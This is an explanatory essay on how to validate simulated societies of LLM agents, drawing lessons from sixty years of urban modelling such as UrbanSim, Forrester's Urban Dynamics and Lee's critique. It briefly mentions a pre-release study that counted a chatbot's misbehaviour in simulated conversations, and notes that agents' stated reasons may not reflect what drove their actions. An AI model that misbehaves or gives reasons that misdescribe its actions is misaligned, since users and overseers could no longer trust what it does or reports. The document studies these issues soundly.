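# Validating Simulated Societies of AI Agents for Policy Use: Lessons from Urban Simulation

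## Urban models, societies of AI agents, and what validation means

An urban model is a computer program that simulates how the locations of households, jobs, buildings and trips in a city region change over time. Planning agencies have used such programs since the 1960s to forecast growth and to test a highway, a rail line or a zoning change before paying for it. An agent society is a newer kind of simulation that places many LLM agents in a shared environment. Each LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, determines what one actor does next. Researchers, companies and governments run agent societies to see how a crowd might respond to a rule, much as planners do with urban models, or what might happen once AI systems trade and negotiate with one another.

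Urban models and societies of AI agents both produce detailed, plausible histories of events that have not happened, and somebody has to judge when to believe them. *Time to Close the Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations* (Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues, 2026) reports that its field has no agreed way to make that judgment, even as such simulations spread through policy analysis and epidemiology. Urban modellers have argued over the same problem for about sixty years.

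### One year in an urban model

UrbanSim, which the planning scholar Paul Waddell and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, tracks individual households and jobs. A run starts from a database of the region in a base year, which records each household's size and income, each job's industry, the buildings, and the zoning of the land. The model then simulates one year at a time. The order of the steps differs between versions, but a typical year goes as follows.

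UrbanSim first adds or removes households and jobs until the region's totals match an outside forecast. It therefore distributes growth within the region but does not predict how much growth there will be.

Next, some households and firms move. The program picks the movers at random, using the rates at which households and firms of each type move in real data. For each mover and newcomer it samples a set of vacant homes and gives every home a score, V, which is a weighted sum of features such as price, building age and access to jobs. The probability that the household ends up in home i is

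P(i) = exp(V_i) / Σ_j exp(V_j)

where the sum runs over all the sampled homes. If three homes score 1, 0 and 0, the first has a probability of about 58% and the others about 21% each, and a random draw settles the matter. Economists know this formula as the multinomial logit. The modeller estimates the weights from records of where real households live. Firms' jobs find sites through the same kind of calculation.

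The model then simulates development. Early versions of UrbanSim drew at random whether each 150-metre-square cell of land stayed as it was or changed to another type of development. Newer versions estimate the cost and revenue of the projects that zoning allows and build profitable ones until the region has enough space. A regression, an equation that relates price to the features of a location, then produces the new prices that next year's movers face.

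Every few simulated years, a separate travel model takes the new layout of homes and jobs, assigns trips to roads and transit lines, and returns travel times. UrbanSim converts these into measures of access, such as how many jobs a worker can reach within half an hour, and includes them in the scores. If a new highway shortens trips at the edge of the region, homes there score higher, households and builders follow, and the extra traffic lengthens the trips again. A critic can read every equation, but every weight is an estimate, and errors carry over from one simulated year to the next.

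### One round in an agent society

Agent societies descend from agent-based modelling, in which a programmer writes rules for many individual actors and observes the overall result of their interactions. In *Modelling complexity*, the urban modellers Batty and Torrens (2001) take Thomas Schelling's segregation model as the archetype. Each household in that model has only a mild preference for neighbours of its own group, yet the simulated city ends up sharply divided. In an agent society, the programmer replaces the written rules with written descriptions, and a language model produces the behaviour.

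*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which 100 agents on a simulated social network discuss whether governments should regulate advanced AI. Each agent has a persona, which consists of a short biography and a position on a five-point scale from strongly against regulation to strongly for it. The researchers kept these positions fixed during the run. They also fixed the network, in which a few agents have many connections and most have few.

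In each round, every agent has a 30% chance of becoming active. For each active agent, the program sends the language model a prompt containing the agent's persona, up to five recent posts from its direct neighbours and a memory of the last two rounds. The prompt also lists four permitted actions: post, repost, reply or do nothing. The model returns one action and a brief reason in a fixed format. If a reply or repost doesn't point to a post the agent could see, the program changes it to a new post or no action. The agent's posts can then appear in its neighbours' next prompts. After 15 rounds, or roughly 450 decisions, the researchers count who responded to whom and compute whether agents interacted with their own side more than expected by chance.

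Other simulated societies use the same cycle with different parts. In the market of *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), each trader's prompt states every round that the trader is self-interested and lists the good it produces, its holdings, its results from the last round, recent exchange rates and the neighbours it may trade with. Memory can be far more elaborate than a two-round window. *The Energy Society* (2026) describes the influential Generative Agents design, which stores experiences as ordinary sentences, retrieves the relevant ones, condenses them into broader reflections and uses all of this to plan. Large simulations take a lot of computation. One run of *SocioVerse2* (2026), with 19,235 agents and 15 steps, made about 275,000 calls to the language model.

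UrbanSim models decisions using a score with published weights, whereas an agent society uses a language model. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) points out that it is hard to trace why such a model produced a given decision. The brief reason that each agent returns does not solve this, since it is also generated text and may not describe what produced the action. But the agent can handle situations that no programmer foresaw, such as a sarcastic reply.

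### Verification, calibration and validation

Modellers use several words for checking a simulation, and they mean different things.

- *Verification* is the check that a program does what its builder intended. Example: a test that UrbanSim never puts two households in the same apartment.
- *Calibration* means setting a model's parameters so that its output fits known data. Example: a modeller adjusts the weight on travel time until simulated commutes for 2010 are as long as those in a 2010 survey.
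- *Validation* means checking the output against data that nobody used to build or calibrate the model. Example: the modeller runs the same model on to 2020 and compares the result with the 2020 census.
- A *backcast* is a run that starts from a past year, so that the modeller can compare it with what has happened since. Example: Waddell's team started UrbanSim from 1980 in Eugene-Springfield, Oregon, and compared its 1994 with the real one.
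- A *null model* is the simplest rival prediction, usually that nothing changes. Example: an analyst submits the 1980 map of Eugene-Springfield, unaltered, as the forecast for 1994.
- A *policy effect* is the difference between the outcome with a policy and the outcome without it. Example: the number of households near a new station in one run, minus the number in an otherwise identical run without the rail line.

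Calibration is the step most often mistaken for validation, because both compare model output with real data and both can produce an impressive fit. Batty and Torrens insist that a model tuned to one situation can be tested only on another, which for an urban model means a second city or the same city in a later period. They add that modellers rarely do this. One project tried to run the same land-use and transport models on several cities, but it ran into incompatible data and software and ended inconclusively.

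Independence is even harder to achieve with language models. UrbanSim's equations contain nothing about 1994 unless someone puts it there, but a language model's training data may include newspaper accounts of the event it is asked to re-enact. This problem is called training-data leakage. Because of it, a backcast that would be a fair test of an urban model may instead measure a language model's recall.

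A convincing transcript does not count as any of these checks. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) argues against the common inference that if agents sound human individually, a network of them behaves like a society.

The policy effect is usually what a government wants to know, and it is the hardest thing on the list to check, because only one of the two outcomes ever occurs. Suppose a model forecasts 52,000 households in a corridor with a rail line and 50,000 without it. The city builds the line, and the corridor ends up with 60,000. The forecast was off by 13%, but the estimated effect of 2,000 could still be right if the extra households came from a regional boom that would have happened without the line. If the corridor had ended up with exactly 52,000, the estimated effect could still be wrong, because no one can observe how many households there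 would have been without the line. An accurate forecast is therefore at best indirect evidence that the estimated policy effect is right. *SocioVerse2* states that claims about real-world causal effects need validation from outside the simulation.

### Agents as stand-ins for people, and agents as themselves

Validating a simulated society of AI agents first requires deciding which real thing to compare it with. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of several hundred simulation studies, separates work that uses language models as proxies for humans from work on how the AI systems themselves behave, though the same code can serve either purpose.

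*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) recreates a technology forum on Voat, a site similar to Reddit, using persona agents as stand-ins for the forum's users and a catalogue of links those users had shared. As a model of those users, the simulation's success depends on how closely it matches what they did, which is on record.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) studied AI agents as themselves rather than as stand-ins for people. In December 2025, Claude models interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then an agent for each employee haggled with the others over real belongings without human intervention. The company ran four copies of the market at once and honoured the trades from one, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The relevant comparison for validating the result is with other AI agents that trade for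 other owners, in less friendly conditions than an office market among colleagues, rather than with how people would have bargained.

The two uses call for opposite readings of the same observation. The stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, sold items for $3.64 more on average than the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 got for the same items. In a simulation of human sellers, a price that depended on the researcher's choice of language model would be a defect, because the humans being simulated have not changed. In Project Deal, the price difference is a finding about markets where some people have better agents than others. That finding goes out of date quickly, because a newer model is in effect a different population.

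Another difference is that data on human behaviour often exist before the simulation does, while data on a new AI system arrive only once people use it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) faced this limit at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They had an unreleased chatbot continue past user conversations, counted its misbehaviour, and repeated the count on real conversations after release. This was validation in the strict sense, but of one chatbot rather than a society.

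Some studies need both checks. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) uses LLM agents as "digital twins" of human shoppers to test Rufus, a shopping assistant already in wide use. The twins have to resemble shoppers, and the version of Rufus being tested has to resemble the one customers will use.

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, go further and propose studying AI agent societies in their own right. They call a society "valid" if its members have their own objectives, live under shared rules, decide autonomously, and interact over time in large enough numbers to produce patterns that no individual explains. This is a second sense of "valid", and it is easy to confuse with the first. A society could meet all four conditions and still be a poor guide to any system that a company deploys.

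### Three strengths of claim

How much checking a simulation needs depends on what researchers want to conclude from it. Ye and colleagues distinguish three strengths of claim. An exploratory probe uses a simulation to generate a hypothesis or show that some dynamic is possible, a mechanism claim explains why a collective outcome arises, and a policy claim evaluates an intervention. In their simulated social network, for example, a probe might show that like-minded users can drift into separate clusters. A mechanism claim might be that the clusters form because users see too many posts from their own side. A policy claim would be that a platform that changes its feed will reduce the clustering.

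Ye and colleagues ask for more evidence as claims move from probes to mechanisms to policy. For a probe, it is enough to show that the result does not depend on a single prompt, random seed or language model. A mechanism claim requires variations in how the simulation specifies agents, memory, interaction, environment and measurement. Policy claims require the most evidence, because readers may take a simulated effect for a prediction. Ye and colleagues ask for still more evidence for simulations with few built-in constraints and for fields such as public health. Their concern comes partly from their own experiments, in which changing the layout of a persona but not its content moved cooperation by up to 76 percentage points.

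Ye and colleagues consider the objection that language models are not people, so their output cannot be evidence about human society however stable it is, and simulations should only suggest hypotheses. They answer that a result which survives many variations on several models deserves more weight than one that does not, even if it remains weaker than evidence from human subjects. That is fair, but a stable result can still be wrong, and they describe the audits as showing whether a finding is steady enough to be worth validating. The lowest level of their scale is less contested. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, argue that simulations can already serve exploratory research and theory building. The objection also has much less force when AI agents are studied as AI agents. Ye and colleagues wrote their scale for simulations of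 people, but its three levels apply just as well to a market of AI traders, where the language model is the thing under study.

### Usefulness without accurate forecasts

The lowest rung matters because some systems may never be predictable in the way the highest rung seems to require. Batty and Torrens make this case for cities. Their first reason is variety. A map of 10,000 cells, each either developed or not, has 2 to the power of 10,000 possible states, a number with more than 3,000 digits, and that leaves out the rules that lead from one state to the next. Their second reason is openness. A model needs a boundary, but a city's financial district depends on other cities, which depend on others in turn, so events outside the boundary keep affecting what happens inside it.

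Their third reason is that rich models are harder to test. A simple model has so few assumptions that a modeller can test them all. A rich model includes long chains of steps, such as a developer buying land, assembling plots and waiting, because these steps matter, but modellers have hardly any observations of them and so cannot test them separately. Different sets of rules can also produce the same final map, so a good match doesn't show which rules were at work. This is a particular problem for claims about mechanisms.

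Batty and Torrens themselves note a limit to this argument. Cities look much more stable at coarse scales than at fine ones because small fluctuations average out. A county may therefore be predictable even if a single block is hard to predict.

On their account, that leaves a range of uses, from models for discussion to models for hard numbers. People can use a model to teach, focus an argument, or lay out "what if" scenarios that mark the bounds of a debate, and for those purposes its forecasts need not come true. Companies that test AI systems have reached a similar position through practice. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes simulated conversations that test a customer-service agent before it serves real customers. Batches of 100 ran in under ten minutes and exposed failed calls to other software. Such faults are worth fixing even if the simulation gets their frequency wrong.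 The simulation replaced any tool that would change real records with a mock, so it did not test how the back-end systems behaved, and the decision to deploy still depended on live evaluation.

Batty and Torrens still want every model, simple or complex, to mix exploration with some calibration against data, and they find it hard to see the value of a model with no connection to reality. They also recommend that rival teams build competing models of the same place. They consider a policy model that nobody can validate equivalent to intuition. Such a model can give a planning board a possible outcome to discuss, but the board has no grounds for treating the model's figure for the number of new households as an estimate.

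## How the city models of the 1960s were judged

Critics had judged urban models harshly decades before Batty and Torrens wrote. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, most forecasts were too recent to check against outcomes, so reviewers interviewed the people who had commissioned and built the models, read the equations, and built altered versions to see whether the conclusions held.

### Two models for urban renewal

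In the 1960s the US government gave cities grants through the Community Renewal Program to plan urban renewal, the clearing and rebuilding of run-down districts. San Francisco and Pittsburgh used the program to build computer models. Renewal has side effects that are hard to trace by hand. If a city demolishes 500 cheap flats, the tenants look for homes elsewhere, rents in the next district may rise, and landlords there may start or stop repairing their buildings. The models were supposed to predict these effects before demolition began.

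San Francisco hired the consulting firm Arthur D. Little to build a model, which *A Simulation Model for Renewal Programming* describes. It simulated how private owners' decisions and public policies affected who lived in the city's housing and what condition the buildings were in. The model left out transport and access to jobs. A summary from the time attributed this partly to the city's small area and partly to the care the modellers had taken with other influences on housing choice.

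In Pittsburgh, the CONSAD Research Corporation and the University of Pittsburgh did the modelling. The city's program set out to survey the physical, economic, social and governmental sides of renewal, and it produced a long series of documents, including CONSAD's *CRP Progress Report Number 5, Simulation Model* (1964).

The models took a lot of time and data to build. Arthur D. Little's *Data abstracts, San Francisco community renewal program* (1963) runs to 393 pages. The planning professor Britton Harris surveyed the field for a 1967 conference, whose proceedings the Highway Research Board published as *Urban Development Models* (1968). One builder told the organisers that the idea for a model had taken three days and its implementation two years. Writing a polished program typically took more than a year, probably mainly because calibration was difficult. But the worst obstacle was data.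 Agencies had often collected their figures without any model in mind, so a builder had to change the model or wait and pay for new figures. Harris added that builders did not work on a model full time, so the years it took should not be converted directly into years of labour.

*Simulating renewal*, a history of San Francisco's program, concludes that the model proved unviable as a planning tool. Garry Brewer, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, studied why such projects disappointed. In *Evaluation and Innovation in Urban Research*, Brewer (1970) drew on two attempts to build simulations for policy and interviewed the participants. They had entered the projects with very different aims, and salesmanship and technical and theoretical weaknesses had also played a part. His larger complaint was that advocates defended simulation by what it could do in principle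 without honestly examining what it had done in practice.

In a later book on the San Francisco and Pittsburgh models, Brewer judged them on four grounds, which DeLeon (1973) listed in a review of the book, *Problems in Urban Modeling*. The pragmatic ground is whether officials could get an answer they needed while the decision was still open. The technical ground covers the data, the program and the tests. The theoretical ground is whether the model's relationships make sense as an account of a city, which covers choices such as San Francisco's omission of transport. The ethical ground is whose interests the model takes into account and who answers for the result, which matters because a renewal plan can evict families who had no say in commissioning the model.

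A model can pass on one of these grounds and fail on another. For example, a program may run without errors but be ready only after the council has voted. Brewer's method can therefore show that a model was unfit for its purpose, and often why, which a statistic on forecast error would not. It is much less useful for estimating how many homes the San Francisco model would have misplaced by 1970. Two case studies are also too few to estimate a failure rate for the field.

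According to *Simulating renewal*, many experts of the time who appraised the San Francisco model still affirmed that planners could model and manage a city once they had the right technology. Brewer objected to this "in principle" argument, but it has persisted because technology has improved.

### Urban Dynamics and its critics

The most famous urban model of the period came from outside planning. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had founded system dynamics, a method for simulating how quantities accumulate and influence one another over time. In 1968 John Collins, a former mayor of Boston, moved into the office next to Forrester's, and their conversations led to Forrester's book *Urban Dynamics* (1969).

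The model tracks nine quantities, which Forrester called levels. Three are businesses (new, mature and declining), three are types of housing (premium, worker and underemployed) and three are groups of people (managers and professionals, labour, and the underemployed). Flows fill and drain each level. Premium housing ages into worker housing, then into housing for the underemployed, and is eventually demolished. The speed of each flow depends on the levels. For example, the number of underemployed people who move to the city each year depends on how attractive it is to them, including how much housing is available. The simulated city grows and then stagnates after about 250 years.

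Forrester then added policies to the model and simulated the next 50 years. One policy built low-cost housing for 5% of the underemployed each year. In the model, the new homes attract more poor people to the city and occupy land that businesses could have used, so more people compete for fewer jobs. Forrester concluded that the policy harmed the city, and his main recommendation was to demolish slum housing. He presented his argument to Congress in October 1970, and the paper based on that testimony, Forrester (1971), warns against continuing to rely on past approaches to social problems.

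The conclusion rested on very little city data. Forrester modelled a generic city, set many of the numbers by judgment, and did not fit the equations to any real city's history. *The Limits of "Urban Dynamics"*, a review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, noted that liberals had condemned the book for questioning programs they valued, while some libertarians championed it because they liked its conclusions. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) responded to the controversy by funding a two-year, $210,000 effort to validate the model, with the city of Lowell, Massachusetts, as the pilot. By then Forrester had already published the recommendation and argued for it before Congress. The book drew many reviews, and RAND's *Policy Analysis by Computer Simulation* appraised the critics as well as the book.

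The most informative critics modified Forrester's model. In *An Examination of Four Housing Policies for New York City* (1972), Kenneth Rider built a model of New York's housing market based on Forrester's design, using the city's own figures on housing stock, rents, operating expenses and return on capital. Rider agreed with Forrester that restricting new housing and demolishing more slums would drive poor people out, because they could no longer find adequate homes. But Rider found little effect on the availability of jobs or on people's chances of moving up, the benefits that were supposed to justify the demolition.

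In another 1972 test, researchers changed the model's boundary. Forrester's original version, which covered one city, strongly indicated that, of the programs tested, only slum clearance reduced urban poverty. When the researchers applied the programs nationwide, job training also reduced poverty, but providing jobs still did not. When they modeled the whole national economy, including suburbs, providing jobs reduced poverty too. One reason to expect such reversals is that a one-city model does not count the poverty of people who leave. That cannot be the whole explanation, because slum clearance still looked effective in the first national version. A council that had seen only the one-city model would have rejected job training and providing jobs, which other versions supported.

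Karen Jarzynka reran the model more than thirty years later in *Low Income Housing in the Context of Jay Forrester's Urban Dynamics* (2006) and questioned how Forrester counted homes. His model puts condemned and empty buildings in the same category as usable cheap housing, so the simulated city already has more cheap homes than poor households when the program starts building more, and the new homes look pointless. When Jarzynka moved the unlivable buildings into a separate category, overcrowding appeared, the city became less attractive to the underemployed, their numbers fell, and fewer of them were out of work. Little else changed, and Jarzynka concluded that the result did not refute Forrester's model.

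Jarzynka next questioned a multiplier in Forrester's equations that lets subsidised housing make poor people up to three times as likely to move to the city, on top of the pull of available homes. Jarzynka thought this was far too high because federal money reaches most cities, so no single city stands out, and waiting lists for subsidised homes are long. Forrester had published no test of how much this number affected the results. When Jarzynka removed the effect, the underemployed population was smaller and the employment ratio slightly better, but the curves kept their shapes. An assumption can look absurd and still have little influence on the result, which readers could not tell from the equations alone.

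Detroit was a harder case for Forrester. In his model, business construction depends mainly on available land, so demolishing slums leads to new jobs. Detroit had 60,000 empty lots and had used slum clearance and zoning to assemble large tracts for industry near transport links, but the businesses did not come, and the car companies moved to places with cheaper labour. Rider's New York model and Jarzynka's Detroit example both cast doubt on the link between cleared land and jobs.

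Jarzynka also objected to Forrester's measure of success. Forrester judged a city by its economic health, but an official could reasonably judge it by minimum living standards, or by who gains and who loses from demolition. Data cannot settle this disagreement because it is about values, and readers can discover it only if the modeller states the measure of success.

### Lee's seven faults

In 1973 the planning scholar Douglass Lee published *Requiem for Large-Scale Models*, which became the best-known attack on urban modelling. Lee argued that large models had achieved none of their promoters' goals and were unlikely to achieve them. The essay lists seven faults, often called the seven sins, which Benenson summarises in the lecture slides *The Revival of Urban Modeling*.

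- *Hypercomprehensiveness* is the attempt to explain too much with one model. Forrester applied the same method to a company in 1961, a city in 1969 and the whole world in 1971.
- *Grossness* means that a model is too coarse for the decision it is supposed to inform. *Urban Dynamics* has three kinds of housing and no map, so a council could not use it to choose which neighbourhood to rebuild.
- *Hungriness* is an enormous appetite for data. Boston's EMPIRIC model worked from changes between two dates, so its builders needed employment figures for small areas in 1950, and the search for them delayed the final calibration.
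- *Wrongheadedness* is a gap between what a model supposedly represents and what its equations do. Benenson calls this fault "tuningness", the habit of adjusting a model until its output looks reasonable.
- *Complicatedness* means that the modellers no longer understand their own creation. A model with only 20 variables has 190 pairs that could affect each other.
- *Mechanicalness* refers to distortions that come from computation itself. In a city, households choose homes while prices respond, but a program has to calculate one before the other, and the order can affect the result.
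- *Expensiveness* covers data, staff and computing. HUD's $210,000 for *Urban Dynamics* paid for work on a model that already existed.

Wrongheadedness is the hardest to spot from outside, and highway planning is an example. *Land-Use-Transportation Planning Studies* (Brown, Ginn and colleagues, 1972) describes the standard method that nearly every US city had used since a 1953 study of Detroit. Planners forecast where homes and jobs would be, estimated the trips these would generate, and then tested road networks against the trips. They could use the method to compare two highways, but it assumed that neither would change where people lived or worked. Critics also pointed out that such forecasts might come true because the agency built the roads, so even an accurate forecast was weak evidence for the method.

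The same planning studies show how tuning works. To estimate trips between zones, many of them used a gravity model:

T = S × P × A / D^b

Here T is the number of trips from one zone to another, P is a measure of the origin such as its population, A is the attraction of the destination, D is the distance or travel cost between them, and S is a scaling factor that makes the totals add up. Modellers chose the exponent b so that the formula reproduced current trips. Typical values were about 1 for work and 2.5 for shopping, so before rescaling, doubling the distance halves work trips and cuts shopping trips by about 82%. The modellers then assumed that b would stay the same for decades, although it differed between cities and a good fit to current trips doesn't test whether it is stable over time.

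Fixing one of the faults Lee identified can make another worse. Dividing the city into smaller zones makes a model less coarse, for example, but it requires more data and money and adds more interactions to understand. Lee therefore recommended building small models. His guidelines were to start from a particular policy problem, keep the model very simple, make it understandable to its users, and balance theory, objectivity and intuition. A council deciding whether to allow taller buildings near one station might need only a list of sites with their construction costs and likely rents.

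Some of Forrester's followers moved to simpler methods. In Concord they used simple models of the feedbacks behind migration and growth. In Marlborough they skipped formal modelling and turned the theory into a verbal argument for protecting older inner neighbourhoods. Others kept developing models, and a heavily revised one guided plans for Palm Coast to grow from 3,000 people to 224,000 over 80 years.

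### The replies to Lee

Harris became one of Lee's main opponents, though he knew the practical troubles well. His report on the 1967 conference had described the missing data, the delays and the labour of calibration five years before the *Requiem*. *The Real Issues Concerning Lee's "Requiem"* (1994) nevertheless defended the need for models in planning, because planners have to compare the consequences of plans that nobody has carried out, and in a city those consequences interact. On this view, a small model that ignores the effect of roads on housing can mislead. The strength of this argument depends on the decision. Interactions may be most of what matters for a regional rail network, but Lee's advice looks better for a single building permit.

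Lee's description also did not fit every model of the period. Benenson credits 1960s modellers with studying how much their results varied from run to run. One team simulated Greensboro, North Carolina, from 1948 onwards in squares of 300 by 300 metres. They compared the median run with the actual city of 1960 instead of picking the run that fitted best, which is a safeguard against tuning.

Lee returned to the subject in 1994, in the same journal issue as Harris's reply. Computers had become far cheaper, which weakened the charge that the models were too expensive, but Lee still found them short on theory and hard for outsiders to examine. A 2014 commentary, *Forty years after Lee's Requiem*, asked in its subtitle whether the field was beyond the seven sins. Modellers writing in 2018 acknowledged that critics still complained that the models needed too much data and were too complicated,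 and that some models had failed to deliver useful policy analysis. They also blamed planners for showing little interest in how transport and land use affect each other and for being unwilling to pay for models. If the modellers are right, some models went unused for reasons unrelated to their quality.

None of the seven faults measures forecast error. A complicated, expensive model that needed a lot of data could still forecast better than a simple, transparent one. The critics could show that a model lacked a causal link its users needed, or that a conclusion reversed when someone redrew the boundary. Measuring a forecast's error requires comparing it with an outcome, as the UrbanSim team later did in Oregon.

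### The same faults in agent societies

LLM agents remove one of the old modeller's largest tasks, writing and estimating a rule for every kind of behaviour. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, describes EconAgent, in which such agents decide how to work and spend in an economy with financial markets and taxes. Its builders did not have to estimate a separate equation for each kind of household. Harris noticed in 1967 that models which needed no calibration took much less programming, and an agent society can also start without calibration. But the data that were so hard to collect for the old models also tied them to particular places. Without such data, a simulated San Francisco may contain little specific to the city beyond what the language model learned in training.

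Grossness is harder to recognise in a simulation built from AI agents. *Urban Dynamics* was visibly coarse, whereas an agent society may contain thousands of individuals with jobs, families and opinions. The survey cites a study in which language models voted on urban projects and had difficulty representing diverse and unbiased viewpoints. If a thousand agents with different biographies give much the same answer, the simulation provides roughly as much information as an average, although it appears to represent a thousand people.

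Language models make the problem of complicatedness worse. Forrester's critics could find the multiplier for subsidised housing, set it to 1 and see what happened, but a language model has no labelled number for a persona's attitude to housing. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling* (2025) argues that language models may worsen the long-standing problems of agent-based simulation, partly because their opacity makes it harder to work out what caused a collective result. The objection is weaker when agents represent deployed AI systems, such as AI traders in a market, because the real systems are just as opaque and the simulation should not be easier to understand than what it represents.

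Wrongheadedness gets worse for a related reason, because a prompt can describe an agent as sensitive to rent without guaranteeing that rent affects its decisions. A critic of the highway method could see from a flow diagram that nothing led from roads back to land use, but a researcher using agents has to change the rent and measure the response. Researchers should also change details that ought not to matter, such as the persona layout that made so much difference in Ye and colleagues' experiments. Prompts are also easy to reword until the conversations sound right, with no trace of the discarded versions, whereas changing the exponent in a gravity model at least leaves a number to report.

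Researchers are still drawn to scale, as they were in the 1960s. *CitySim* (2025) applies LLM agents to both urban behaviour and the dynamics of a whole city, and *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) aims for a far larger population. Size is not a fault in itself, but adding agents does not make a simulation better at answering a particular policy question. Mechanicalness also persists. The agents in Ye and colleagues' social network take turns in rounds and choose from a menu of four actions, which real people don't do.

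Money remains a constraint, though much of it now goes on calls to language models. The survey of urban agents lists excessive time and token costs among the main obstacles to large simulations. Companies usually charge by the token, a unit of text. The AgentTorch framework addresses this by creating archetypes, each with its own combination of characteristics, so that it doesn't repeat the simulation for agents who would behave alike. Its developers used it to simulate isolation and employment during the COVID-19 pandemic. This saves a great deal of computation but makes the population coarser, the same trade-off between expense and coarseness that Lee's modellers faced.

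Agent societies can also become impossible to rerun, a problem Lee did not have to consider. Jarzynka could rerun *Urban Dynamics* 37 years after it was published because Forrester had printed the equations. But if a researcher builds a society on a company's hosted language model, nobody can repeat the run once the company withdraws the model, even if the researcher has published every prompt and line of code. Models with downloadable weights avoid this if someone keeps a copy.

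## Running urban models from a past year to a known outcome

A backcast supplies the measurement that Lee and Forrester's critics lacked. How much a good match with the known outcome means depends on how much information about the later years the modeller put into the model, and on how well a much simpler forecast would have scored.

In the best-known early example, Waddell's team simulated Eugene-Springfield from 1980 to 1994 on a grid of 150-metre cells. The team measured the match with the known outcome by correlation, which is 1 when two sets of figures rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they are unrelated. For quantities such as jobs, population and housing, the correlation was about 0.8 for single cells and about 0.9 for larger zones. Other backcasts also match better over larger areas, because a household placed in the wrong cell is often still in the right zone.

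Eric Miller and co-authors published a longer test in 2011. Their model, ILUTE, simulates individual people, families and homes in the Toronto region, and they ran it over the twenty years from 1986. ILUTE generates births, deaths and marriages itself, whereas UrbanSim takes the region's total population from an outside forecast. A backcast of ILUTE can therefore fail in more ways, so a success would be stronger evidence for the model.

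### Utah's test and its outside reviewers

The most openly documented test of UrbanSim produced some poor results. It covered the Wasatch Front, the urban region around Salt Lake City. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, had sued federal agencies over transport plans there, and the 2002 settlement committed the state to test how the region's travel model responded to new highways. The Federal Highway Administration also paid for an evaluation of UrbanSim in the region, and Waddell, Franklin and Britting (2003) report the results in *UrbanSim*.

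A panel of five outside experts, including Miller, met in June 2003 and told the team to make its last small adjustments to the model, then lock it for the rest of the testing. The panel said the team should run the locked model from 1997 to 2002 and compare the results with the best available data at two or more levels of geographic detail. If feasible, the team should also produce a 2002 forecast with the region's existing method to compare with UrbanSim's.

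The team ran the model from 1997 to 2003. It planned to compare the result with 2003 data, but its population and employment tables contain no observed data after 2000 and no forecast from the old method. Even so, the population figures show large errors. Utah County, south of Salt Lake City, had 365,199 people in 2000, but UrbanSim's figure for 2003 was 303,618, which is 17% lower. The simulated county grew by about 1,400 people a year, while the real one had grown by about 10,700 a year during the 1990s. Salt Lake County had the opposite problem, growing by about 21,000 people a year in the simulation, compared with roughly 16,000 a year in the 1990s.

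Some of Utah County's shortfall was probably there before the simulation began. UrbanSim's database had 295,204 people in the county in 1997, but linear interpolation between the 1990 and 2000 figures gives about 333,000. A backcast tests the starting data and the equations together, so an error in the final total does not show which of them caused it.

The model's job forecast erred in the opposite direction, with too much growth in Utah County and too little in Salt Lake County. The regional council distrusted the observed job figures and warned that errors in them would mix with errors in the forecast.

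Waddell and colleagues traced part of the trouble to land prices. They had used observed 1997 prices to estimate how households, firms and builders respond to prices, but once the simulation started, the model used prices it generated itself. Where these differed from the observed prices, households and jobs shifted until the model settled down. Salt Lake County lost jobs for the first five or six simulated years before the trend reversed. The backcast lasted six years, so it fell almost entirely within this unsettled period. That makes it a harsh test of a model meant to run to 2030, but a five-year forecast would cover the same unsettled years.

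The team also ran the ten-year simulation ten times, changing only the random draws. The results varied less for larger areas, and the variation did not grow noticeably over time. This suggests that chance had a limited effect on the results, but comparing the runs cannot reveal errors they all share, which is why later work on UrbanSim put uncertainty intervals around its forecasts.

In the report from its June meeting, the panel listed requirements but gave no verdict on the model. Besides the backcast, it wanted a future version of UrbanSim to be estimated from data on people who had moved, because the existing version relied on a single snapshot of where everyone lived. Waddell and colleagues concluded that nobody could say definitively how accurate the results were in absolute terms. They expected that, once they had resolved the problems with its inputs, the model would be usable for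 baseline forecasts and large projects but less suitable for small projects such as minor highway improvements.

The council kept going with UrbanSim. Li, Hacker and colleagues (2008), in *Integrated Modeling for Regional Transport Planning*, describe it as part of the system the council uses to prepare long-range forecasts and evaluate scenarios. The alternative was the old method, which applied growth rates to each zone according to its density and had no link from new roads to land use. Waddell, Ulfarsson and colleagues (2007), in *Incorporating land use in metropolitan transportation planning*, note that very few metropolitan planning agencies tried to model that link. An agency asked how a highway will affect growth may prefer a rough estimate to none, but its decision to adopt the model is not evidence that the estimate is right.

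### Totals flatter a model

A newer test shows how much the choice of measure matters. *How well do urban models predict the future of cities?*, by the company that now develops UrbanSim, describes a run of the model for the Kansas City region from 2010 to 2020. The model worked at the level of census blocks, and the company compared the results with the 2020 census by tract, an area about the size of a neighbourhood. The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.974 for the number of households in each tract, but 0.734 for the change in that number since 2010.

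The two figures describe the same run. Most tracts in 2020 had nearly as many households as in 2010, and the model started from the 2010 count, so most of the answer was already in the input. A little algebra shows how much this is worth. Call the spread of household counts between tracts S and the spread of their changes over the decade D, both as standard deviations. If large tracts are no more likely to grow than small ones, the old counts correlate with the new ones at

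r = S / √(S² + D²)

With invented but plausible values of 700 for S and 150 for D, the formula gives 0.978. The table compares three forecasts for a region with these values.

| Forecast for 2020 | Correlation with real totals | Correlation with real changes |
|---|---|---|
| The 2010 counts, unaltered | 0.978 | undefined, since it predicts no change |
| Changes of a realistic size, scattered over tracts at random | 0.956 | 0 |
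| Changes that match the real ones as well as Kansas City's did | 0.988 | 0.734 |

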